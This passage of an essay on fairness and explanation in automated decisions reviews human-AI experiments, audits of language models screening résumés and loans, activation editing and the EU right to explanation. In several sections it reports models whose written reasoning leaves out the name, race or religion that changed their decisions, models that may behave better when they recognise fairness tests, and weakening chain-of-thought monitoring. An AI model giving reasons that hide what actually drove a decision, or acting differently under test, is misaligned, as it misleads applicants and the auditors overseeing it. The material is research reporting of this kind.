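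The participants received facts about groups instead of explanations of decisions, and the researchers kept only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. The result still shows why fairness ratings cannot replace counting outcomes. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) suggests that such mismatches may arise because people judge fairness mainly by their own understanding of how a system works and which inputs it uses.

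### More overrides, but no better aimed

Schoeffer and colleagues tested that idea by asking 600 people, recruited online, to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person described was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommendation appeared beside each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Recruiters use similar predictions to find candidates, and someone the system misclassifies may never hear about a suitable job.

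The researchers built two models, one using 543 job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other using 214 words that predict gender, including "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". They chose biographies for which both models made the same recommendation. A third of the participants saw the job-related words highlighted with LIME, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. Both models were simple enough for the highlights to describe them accurately, so the usual doubts about importance scores hardly apply.

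All of the AI's mistakes in the chosen biographies followed gender stereotypes.

| | AI recommends "teacher" | AI recommends "professor" |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are teachers | 3 | 0 |
| Women who are professors | 3 (wrong) | 1 |
| Men who are teachers | 1 | 3 (wrong) |
| Men who are professors | 0 | 3 |

The AI alone was right in 8 of 14 cases, or 57 percent. Participants were right 59.5 percent of the time without highlights, 56.9 percent with job-related highlights and 58.0 percent with gendered ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

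In one study, participants who saw job-related words in the explanations rated the AI's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.54, although both groups received identical recommendations. Those who rated its fairness lowest overrode 52 percent of the recommendations, compared with 31 percent among those who rated it highest. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's university summary of the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when they saw gendered words than when they saw job-related ones. But they overrode more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, and the ratio between the two did not improve.

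The highlights did change how mistakes were divided between women and men. Without them, participants mistook 41 percent of women professors for teachers, but only 22 percent of men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to about 10, because participants recognised more of the women professors and fewer of the men. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, because participants became more likely to call anyone a professor, especially men, and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men.

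Gendered highlights made the decisions fairer if fairness means equal error rates. Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying that explanations do not lead people to make "fairer decisions", which leaves out this result. However, a participant who ignored the biographies and tossed a coin would have misjudged about half of the people in every group, eliminating the gap in error rates. A smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that anyone caught an unfair recommendation.

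The choice of biographies also made indiscriminate suspicion look harmless. Exactly half of the 12 stereotyped recommendations were wrong, so participants could override them at random without losing accuracy. On a more typical set of biographies, both models were right far more than half the time, and the same suspicion would have led participants to reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones. A seller could also exploit these reactions by having its software highlight only words that look relevant to the job. Users would probably consider the software fairer and override it less, even if its recommendations were just as stereotyped.

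### When the explanation shows only a proxy

The word "husband" clearly indicates gender, but many proxies are less obvious. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared stating gender directly with using a less obvious proxy, in real loan applications from the lending website Prosper. They added an invented gender to each application and, for some participants, replaced it with an invented university. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made the university a proxy for gender.

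The researchers deliberately trained biased models. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The women's rate of favourable predictions was 67 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination.

The 350 participants each judged ten applicants. Some saw a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant, and the others saw only the prediction. Then everyone learned that the AI had failed the 80 percent test. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

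The table gives the main changes, and "n.s." marks those that were not statistically significant. The last column is the women's approval rate divided by the men's.

| Change | Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Women approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender shown, explanation added | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Gender shown with explanation, bias then disclosed | −0.01 (n.s.) | +8 points | +0.09 (n.s.) |
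| University shown, explanation added | +0.11 (n.s.) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| University shown with explanation, bias and link to gender then disclosed | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

When the explanation showed that gender counted against women, people noticed the unfairness and still approved fewer women. When it showed only that certain universities counted against applicants, people did not notice it, and again approved fewer women. Some treated the chart as information about the colleges, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the AI's predictions. They also cite an experiment by Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin on bids in a rental housing market, in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the AI was gone.

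The explanations look better when judged by accuracy. In the invented data, 60 percent of men repaid on time but only 40 percent of women, so following the AI more closely made decisions more accurate, by about 4 points when participants saw gender and 2 when they saw universities. The researchers judged fairness by demographic parity instead, partly because earlier studies had found that laypeople understand it more easily than competing measures, and partly because they could only estimate the true outcomes of the altered applications. A reader who rejects demographic parity as the standard can accept all of their numbers and still deny that the explanations did harm, although American law forbids lenders to consider gender in any case.

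Disclosing the bias seems to have helped most where people had an explanation and learned which universities were associated with women. Part of the improvement could be practice, since no group judged a second set of applicants without a disclosure. Even after a disclosure, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". The ratio of approval rates differed by 0.03 or less between people who had both explanations and disclosures and people who had neither, which is the comparison most relevant to a bank. The disclosures appear to have undone the effect of the explanations without making decisions more equal than they would have been with neither.

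### A parole experiment with the opposite result

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, by Daish, Dix and colleagues, provides the main contrary evidence. Their explanation was a chart showing the size and direction of the AI's overall ethnic bias and how much each input contributed to it. This is closer to a disclosure of test results than to an account of one decision.

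The researchers recruited 48 Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each person decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates based on the Broward County records. The researchers had altered the records so that candidates of each race and sex had the same criminal histories and rate of reoffending. Everyone made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and bias charts, in varying order.

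The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, ignoring the direction of the difference. The average difference was 27 points when people decided alone, 17 when they saw recommendations and 11 when they also saw the charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 percent. The paper's conclusion calls decisions made with charts significantly fairer than those made with recommendations alone, but its abstract calls the improvement marginal.

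Most of the reduction therefore came before anyone saw a chart. The researchers had also balanced the recommendations by race, sex and later reoffending, so there was no racial bias to correct and the AI was right exactly half the time. They generated the bias scores randomly and paired high and low scores equally with each kind of recommendation, so even a participant who understood a chart perfectly could not have used it to decide whether to follow the advice beside it.

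The way the experiment measured bias is a more serious problem. People made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Someone deciding alone judged only four candidates of each race, and an unbiased person could easily be right about three in one group and two in the other, a difference of 25 percentage points. These chance differences shrink as people make more decisions, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

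| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average difference expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
| Reported difference by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Reported difference by sex | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |

The figures for luck are based on an unbiased person who is right about 60 percent of the time in both groups. They match the reported differences so closely that the experiment gives little reason to think the charts reduced bias, or that participants were biased to begin with. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with those figures. The differences by sex fell just as much, although the charts warned only about ethnic bias.

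The charts also seemed to make parole denials more accurate. The share that were correct rose from 45 percent when people decided alone to 63 percent with charts. But the 45 percent figure is surprisingly low. Half of the candidates in every condition reoffended, so people who are right 60 percent of the time should normally be right about more than half of their denials. The figure may reflect how the analysis treated people who denied parole to hardly anyone, a pattern that is more likely with only eight decisions.

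A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and record which group each person favoured, so that chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. It would also use an AI with a real bias, so that following the warning could improve the decisions.

### Who benefited from the explanations

Explanations that named race or gender helped most in noticing unfairness, but mainly for people already inclined to look for it. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, those people were the workers who objected to using race. Goyal and colleagues found that people who generally trusted AI were less likely to notice bias that operated through the university a person had attended. If an organisation relies on its staff to spot discrimination, explanations may therefore give the least help to the staff who need it most.

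Explanations clearly helped few groups of applicants. Highlighting gendered words helped women professors at the expense of men. Explanations of loan predictions led participants to approve fewer loans for women until the participants also learned about the bias. Explanations did not make decisions both more accurate and more equal in either experiment.

These results come mostly from people paid to take part online, and experienced judges or loan officers might use explanations better. From the wider literature on accuracy, Schoeffer and colleagues cite a review which implies that explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in most experiments, but also a study in which they greatly helped people to detect deception. Explanations may work better when they make it easier to check an answer. A recruiter can see from a highlighted word what the AI relied on, but can't tell from it whether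 the person is a professor.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers other kinds of information, such as how fairly the system has treated different groups or which facts it lacked. For instance, a parole officer who knows that the AI has no record of a completed drug treatment programme has a specific reason to depart from its advice in that case. Information about past fairness is less specific, because it can show a loan officer that the AI refuses too many women but not which of them would repay.

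## Language models that screen applicants and explain their choices

Participants in the experiments on biographies, loans and parole saw explanations that researchers had prepared, but a language model can write its own. An employer can give it a résumé, ask whether to interview the candidate, and receive a paragraph about the candidate's skills followed by a yes or no. This paragraph, called a chain of thought, is in ordinary language and is about one person, so it looks like the explanation a rejected applicant would want.

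### How reasoning can leave out what mattered

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each through a long calculation on all the text so far, including its own written reasoning. That reasoning can therefore affect the answer. In a hard arithmetic problem, the model may need to write down intermediate results, which a reader can check. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but they warn that this misses some misbehaviour and may stop working.

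The résumé is also part of the text, and the candidate's name can influence both the answer and which facts the model emphasises without appearing in the reasoning. For a candidate with eight years of experience and no degree, the model might write "strong practical background" and offer an interview under one name, but write "lacks formal qualifications" and reject the candidate under another. Both descriptions are true, but neither reveals that the name changed the decision.

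Karvonen and Marks (2025) suggest in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that résumé screening is especially prone to explanations that hide bias, because a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision. Reading one chain of thought will not expose the bias, so someone has to change the applicant's name, run the model again and compare the decisions.

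### Bias that simple tests missed

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology and added names that suggested the candidate's race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

With a simple prompt, interview rates were almost equal. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, the largest gap was about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with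 a single instruction.

The three commercial models' gaps disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but gaps returned when it also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. That last test used an older version of Claude because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Fairness under one prompt therefore did not guarantee fairness under another, which is the kind of failure critics have in mind when they put robustness first.

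Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers removed those phrases. However, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in job adverts led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones.

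Instructions against bias may fail partly because a model cannot simply disregard what it has read. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers models gave when told to ignore race and gender with those they gave when the prompt omitted that information. The instructions reduced but did not eliminate the biases, and they made the answers less similar to those given without the information.

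Karvonen and Marks then searched the reasoning for mentions of race or gender in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased. They used keywords and had GPT-4o review the text, and found no mention of either. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had received special training in reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black candidates and women for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Changing the name or gender changed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never acknowledged this.

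It is not very surprising that the models didn't mention race or gender, since doing so would have shown that they had broken the prompts' instruction not to consider them. But models also leave out influences they were not told to ignore. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) analysed 21,143 reasons that models gave for choosing between physicians. The reasons were mostly relevant but incomplete. They often mentioned patient ratings and prices, roughly in line with how much these affected the choice. A physician's position in the list accounted for 8.2 percent of the total influence on choices, but at most 4 percent of the reasons mentioned it. Gender and ethnicity accounted for 3.0 and 3.5 percent, and each appeared in at most 0.03 percent of the reasons.

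The tone of the reasons may be no more revealing. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models estimated salaries 1 to 3 percent higher for the male version of a matched résumé, but their written rationales for men and women usually differed by no more than 0.01 on a sentiment scale from −1 to +1. Men had the advantage in these salary estimates, so a preference for women at the interview stage does not imply one at every stage.

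### When the name is gone

Many employers remove names before anyone reads a résumé. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this would work by adding one line to anonymous résumés, saying the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. They chose colleges in the same two cities with broadly similar academic standing. The language models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

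A college can also signal prestige or a particular kind of training, so this test alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. An experiment on the models' internal calculations, described below, provides the best evidence that they were.

Résumés contain many other proxies, which a check of importance scores can miss as easily as a reader can. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymous résumés that signal ethnicity and sex through details such as speaking Tamil and practising Indian classical dance, or captaining a rugby team. *Beyond the Name* (2026) held the listed languages constant across 620 résumés and found that demographic information could still be recovered from the prose at a rate of 0.757. An employer that deleted every such clue would also delete much of what distinguishes the candidates.

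### A search for unstated factors

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes they wanted to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that it could also find influences nobody had suspected. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect decisions.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or weakens it.
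3. The model being tested reasons about each version and decides.
4. A statistical test compares the number of decisions that flipped in each direction. If the attribute has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. The test becomes stricter as the number of attributes grows, to limit false alarms.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the attribute as a factor. If it does so in more than 30 percent of the flipped decisions, the method discards the attribute as openly stated.

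A model counts as citing an attribute even when it says the attribute is irrelevant. The researchers tested seven models and found unstated preferences in all three kinds of decision. The ranges in the table are percentage-point differences in acceptance rates.

| Decision | Applications | Women favoured | Racial or ethnic minorities favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 1,336 | 5 models (2.8 to 5.1) | 5 models (2.7 to 5.1) |
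| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models (1.5 to 2.8) | 2 models (2.0 to 6.0) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models (2.6 to 6.0) | 4 models (2.6 to 5.8) |

None of the unstated preferences favoured men or the racial majority. The method also found influences that a conventional audit of race and gender would have missed. Three models approved more loans when an application suggested better English, and two preferred a formal tone. One model was more likely to interview software engineers who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

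Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence associated the applicant with a minority religion instead of the majority one. For two applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion.

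That percentage is hard to interpret because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. The reported level of statistical significance implies that roughly 350 of the 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these flips could have been random, in which case there was no influence of religion to disclose. The same is true of the 63 résumés that Karvonen and Marks examined. But the net shift towards the minority religion was about 90 decisions, and the reasoning mentioned religion in only about 45 of the flips. Even if all those mentions belonged to the net shift, the reasoning would have left out religion's influence on about half of it.

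Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect of an attribute on decisions, which is not automatically unfair. A preference for good English is reasonable when hiring a translator but harder to defend in lending, where it may be a proxy for national origin. A university might defend a preference for minority applicants as compensation for unequal schooling, much as the hypothetical lender added ten points to correct a faulty credit score. Someone who thinks identical applications deserve identical answers would call it discrimination. But a university that relies on a model with this preference has not chosen it and may not know it exists, so nobody can defend it or object to it.

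Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour, and in lending it noted such details but called them irrelevant. Grok's list of unstated preferences was shorter, but only partly because of this openness. Of 30 preferences found in the other models, the method discarded 10 for Grok because Grok mentioned them and 17 because the effect was not statistically significant.

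The method seems fairly reliable at detecting unstated biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour particular attributes, the method detected 85 percent of the planted biases, and it correctly discarded all the biases the model had been told to state openly. Its weakest point is probably the rewriting of applications, which can change more than the intended attribute. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the candidate attributes for this reason, and some flawed ones may have remained. The method also tests only attributes that a language model suggests.

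### Do newer models have the same preferences?

Most of the models in these two studies are now old, and later audits suggest that the size and direction of the bias depend on the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or sex.

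One possible cause of the reversal is post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and social norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage. The advantages of women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates more than doubled. But the models also gave qualifications three to five times as much weight. Before post-training they had hardly distinguished between candidates, so the larger advantages and disadvantages may partly reflect that the models had started to respond to the applications.

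Recent audits have found little or no bias in some of the newest models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. When asked afterwards, the models usually identified obvious fairness tests as tests, so they may behave better when tested. Yet they showed no significant preference in disguised comparisons either, and they rarely identified those as tests. The prompts were short and the models mostly answered without reasoning, similar to the simple setup in which Karvonen and Marks had found almost no bias.

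Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, came closer to real screening by having GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol compare CVs with job descriptions on seven fixed criteria. Adding a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin produced no significant differences between groups. The estimated differences were small, at most a third of a point on a 100-point scale.

Chance had a much larger effect. When the researchers ran the unchanged CVs again, a typical run dropped about 30 percent of the candidates on Luna's usual five-person shortlists and 18 percent of those on Sol's. This is a fairness problem even without discrimination, because consistency is a basic part of a fair procedure. Because of this variation, an employer who tests a model with a single pair of CVs can also easily mistake a chance difference for bias or dismiss real bias as chance.

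Some models still show preferences. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave significantly higher scores to candidates with women's names. The audits that found little bias used different prompts from Karvonen and Marks, so they do not show how the newest models would respond to a company description and an instruction to accept only the best candidates.

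There is less reason to expect that visible reasoning will become a better guide. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable, partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Both are mainly about detecting dangerous behaviour, not discrimination, but models could already screen résumés without written reasoning, as the tests with yes-or-no answers show.

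### Changing the calculation

Since neither instructions nor visible reasoning dealt with the bias, Karvonen and Marks intervened in the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers called activations, which it recalculates at every layer, or stage of processing. Some combinations of these numbers tend to be higher when the text is about, for example, a man or a white person. One can picture such a combination as a direction in space, with the activations for text about men, for instance, tending to lie further along it than those for text about women.

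Affine concept editing removes the difference between the groups along that direction. For race, the procedure at each layer is:

1. Run the model on invented decision scenarios about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it normally varies, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the race direction, u.
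3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. Suppose the group averages lie at 3 and 1, so their midpoint, b, is 2. An activation at 2.7 moves back by 0.7, and one at 1.4 moves forward by 0.6. Both end up at 2, so the difference in their positions along u can no longer affect the later stages of the calculation. The researchers did the same for gender. A simpler method, which sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers.

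The researchers tested the method on four models whose internals are open to anyone. The gaps in interview rates were always below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, even with the company details and selective hiring under which the written instructions had failed. In settings where the models had not been biased, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The researchers also checked whether the method reduced general ability, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Mistral Small and Google's Gemma 2 each lost less than half a percentage point. The larger of two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 points, and the smaller lost 3.7, falling from 73.2 to 69.5 percent.

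The edit also reduced the gap between graduates of different colleges, although the researchers had found the race direction using scenarios that never involved those colleges. They therefore believe the models had inferred race from the college. If prestige alone had caused the gap, removing information about race should have had little effect.

Editing a model's activations has practical limits. An employer that rents a commercial model cannot do it, though the company that owns the model could. Someone also has to decide in advance which attributes to neutralise. The study covered only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female), so its edits would not have corrected a preference for a religion or a formal tone.

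Whether this success counts in favour of explainability depends on who needs the explanation. The researchers learned something about how the models worked and used it to diagnose and correct the college gap. The explanations shown to recruiters and loan officers achieved less. But the procedure requires only examples from each group and some arithmetic. Like the adversarial debiasing that narrowed the gap in Alcarva's loan data, it doesn't require an account of why the model prefers anyone. The researchers discovered the bias and confirmed the correction by comparing interview rates.

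Looking inside a model may also reveal risks that an outcome test misses. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected how several models internally represented a person's expertise, even when the models' answers showed no disparity. Changing this representation could change the models' decisions. A hidden difference that affects no decision is not unfair to anyone, but it gives an auditor a reason to test the model under more conditions.

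In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that invite gender stereotypes but don't give enough information to answer. Step-by-step reasoning raised one model's rate of correct "unknown" answers from 43 to 76 percent on one test, and lowered another model's from 85 to 68 percent on a different test. The researchers concluded that gender bias remained embedded in the models, partly because they could predict from the models' activations whether an answer would be stereotyped. But the activations that lead to an answer should help predict it whether or not the model has a lasting bias, so this is weak evidence of one.

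Editing a model's activations makes it fairer but does not give rejected applicants an explanation they can read or challenge. The edited model's chain of thought may be just as incomplete as the original's, so an employer whose applicants are legally entitled to reasons would still have to find those reasons elsewhere.

A different design, in which language models rate applications against criteria written by experts, might do more for applicants. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They added an artificial advantage for men to the admissions scores and trained models to predict the altered scores. Models that used numerical summaries of the full text, which encoded gender almost perfectly, reproduced the bias. The researchers then had language models rate each application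 on hundreds of expert criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and trained models to predict the biased scores from those ratings alone. These models reduced the disparities between men and women and selected better-qualified students.

Readable criteria helped because they left out most of the information about gender, rather than because anyone read an explanation and corrected a decision. The bias was artificial, and a language model still produced each rating in a way nobody could fully inspect. But a rejected applicant could at least learn which criteria had counted against them and point out a course or job the model had overlooked.

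## The legal right to an explanation

A rejected applicant who is given no reasons can only guess what to correct or how to qualify next time. This is the best argument that fairness requires explanation, because it concerns what people can do about a decision and does not depend on error rates. The European Union and the United States both require reasons for some automated decisions, but they now differ over whether a lender must also be held responsible for unequal results.

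### Why people need reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complicated and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain the dismissals. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions with this much power over people owe them an explanation.

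She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that nothing else would protect it as well, and that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the cost. The interest she has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which combines three abilities. For someone applying to a lender that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income, they would be:

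- representation, such as arguing that the limit is too strict, which requires knowing the limit and the lender's reasons for it
- agency, such as paying off enough debt to qualify next year
- accountability, such as getting a refusal reversed because the lender recorded the wrong debt

Representation and accountability require what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. Agency requires a causal explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what produces the result the institution wants, such as what helps people repay loans. Neither explanation has to describe how a model calculated a particular person's score. The right applies only to institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, because they hold coercive power or control goods that people can hardly do without.

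Vredenburgh also has to show that people need explanations and not just evidence that something may have gone wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* considers such evidence enough to justify a review. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Nobody had explained the rejections, but Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment agency.

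So evidence was enough for Behm. Vredenburgh replies that most people in his position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have complained. Someone rejected because of a poor credit score, for example, is unlikely to know that employers treat these scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the scores are doubtful evidence of it. This is a good reason to make employers state why they use a factor. But Behm's complaint depended on his father's expertise, so the case supports free expert help, which Vredenburgh also recommends, at least as strongly as it supports explanation.

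### The burden on individuals

She recommends experts because an explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what they need, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford expert help. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would cost institutions too much. She proposes instead that institutions explain their rules in general terms and that people have free advisers, much as welfare applicants in Indiana could once phone a caseworker to find out which signature they had forgotten.

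One of her examples shows how much it can help to know the general rule. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The algorithm would record an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, and the government might demand repayment of benefits the person was entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge mistaken notices without more information about their own case. Checking a sample of notices against payslips would also have revealed the errors, but anyone who reads the rule can see that it will produce errors for people with irregular work.

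The fault in the Australian system was visible in the rule itself, but explanations are much less useful when the unfairness lies in a pattern across many decisions. The hypothetical lender that rewarded an unbroken employment record approved 70 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Its 90 refusal letters would all give the same true reason, and none of the 60 women refused could tell from her letter that only 30 men had been refused.

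Vredenburgh accepts this point. She notes that American discrimination law relies on statistical patterns because unfairness is hard to detect in a single case, and that it requires employers to justify their hiring practices once a troubling pattern appears. Her free experts would help by collecting and comparing many people's cases. So at the group level, her proposal depends on counting outcomes, and the explanation comes afterwards.

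Vredenburgh is less convincing about complex models. She suggests explaining them through simpler models that imitate them, and calls such explanations "both possible and cheap". But Balagopalan and colleagues found that these imitations can be markedly less accurate for some groups than for others. Vredenburgh concedes that a misleading imitation could give people an illusion of understanding. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that leave them unable to learn how to comply with the rules.

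Other philosophers reject the right. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg consider a general right to explanation often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

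Judging outcomes would deal with the 90 letters, but it would do little for an applicant whose salary the lender had recorded wrongly. If that happened to one applicant in a thousand, the lender's error rates would hardly change, and the applicant would still need to find out that the recorded salary was the problem.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused to give a customer, called CK in the court documents, a new or extended contract for €10 a month. It refused because an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores, had rated her as too great a risk.

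Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR mentions such a right only in its non-binding preamble.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how little CK learned. The company told her the score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision,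 found that the company had already done enough, so CK went to court herself.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR required.

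In February 2025 the judges ruled that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism worked and the result it had produced for her. They reasoned that the information is meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which CK could not do effectively unless she understood the reasons for the decision. The GDPR also requires the information to be concise and intelligible, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that requirement.

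The company therefore had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An explanation might state that the company had rated her as a risk mainly because she had lived at her address for only six months, and that two years would have been enough. If she had in fact lived there for five years, she would know to correct the length of residence.

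Because the court's test includes the word "actually", a plausible reason that did not affect the decision would not satisfy it. This is a problem for any employer that passes on a language model's stated reasons, since these often omit what influenced the answer.

A short explanation is also harder to verify than a formula. CK could understand the letter about her address, but she couldn't use it to recalculate her score. The court's treatment of trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that considers some information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. By contrast,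 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the makers of COMPAS keep their formula secret in Loomis's case.

The ruling left the Vienna court to decide exactly what CK should receive. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services about the judgment.

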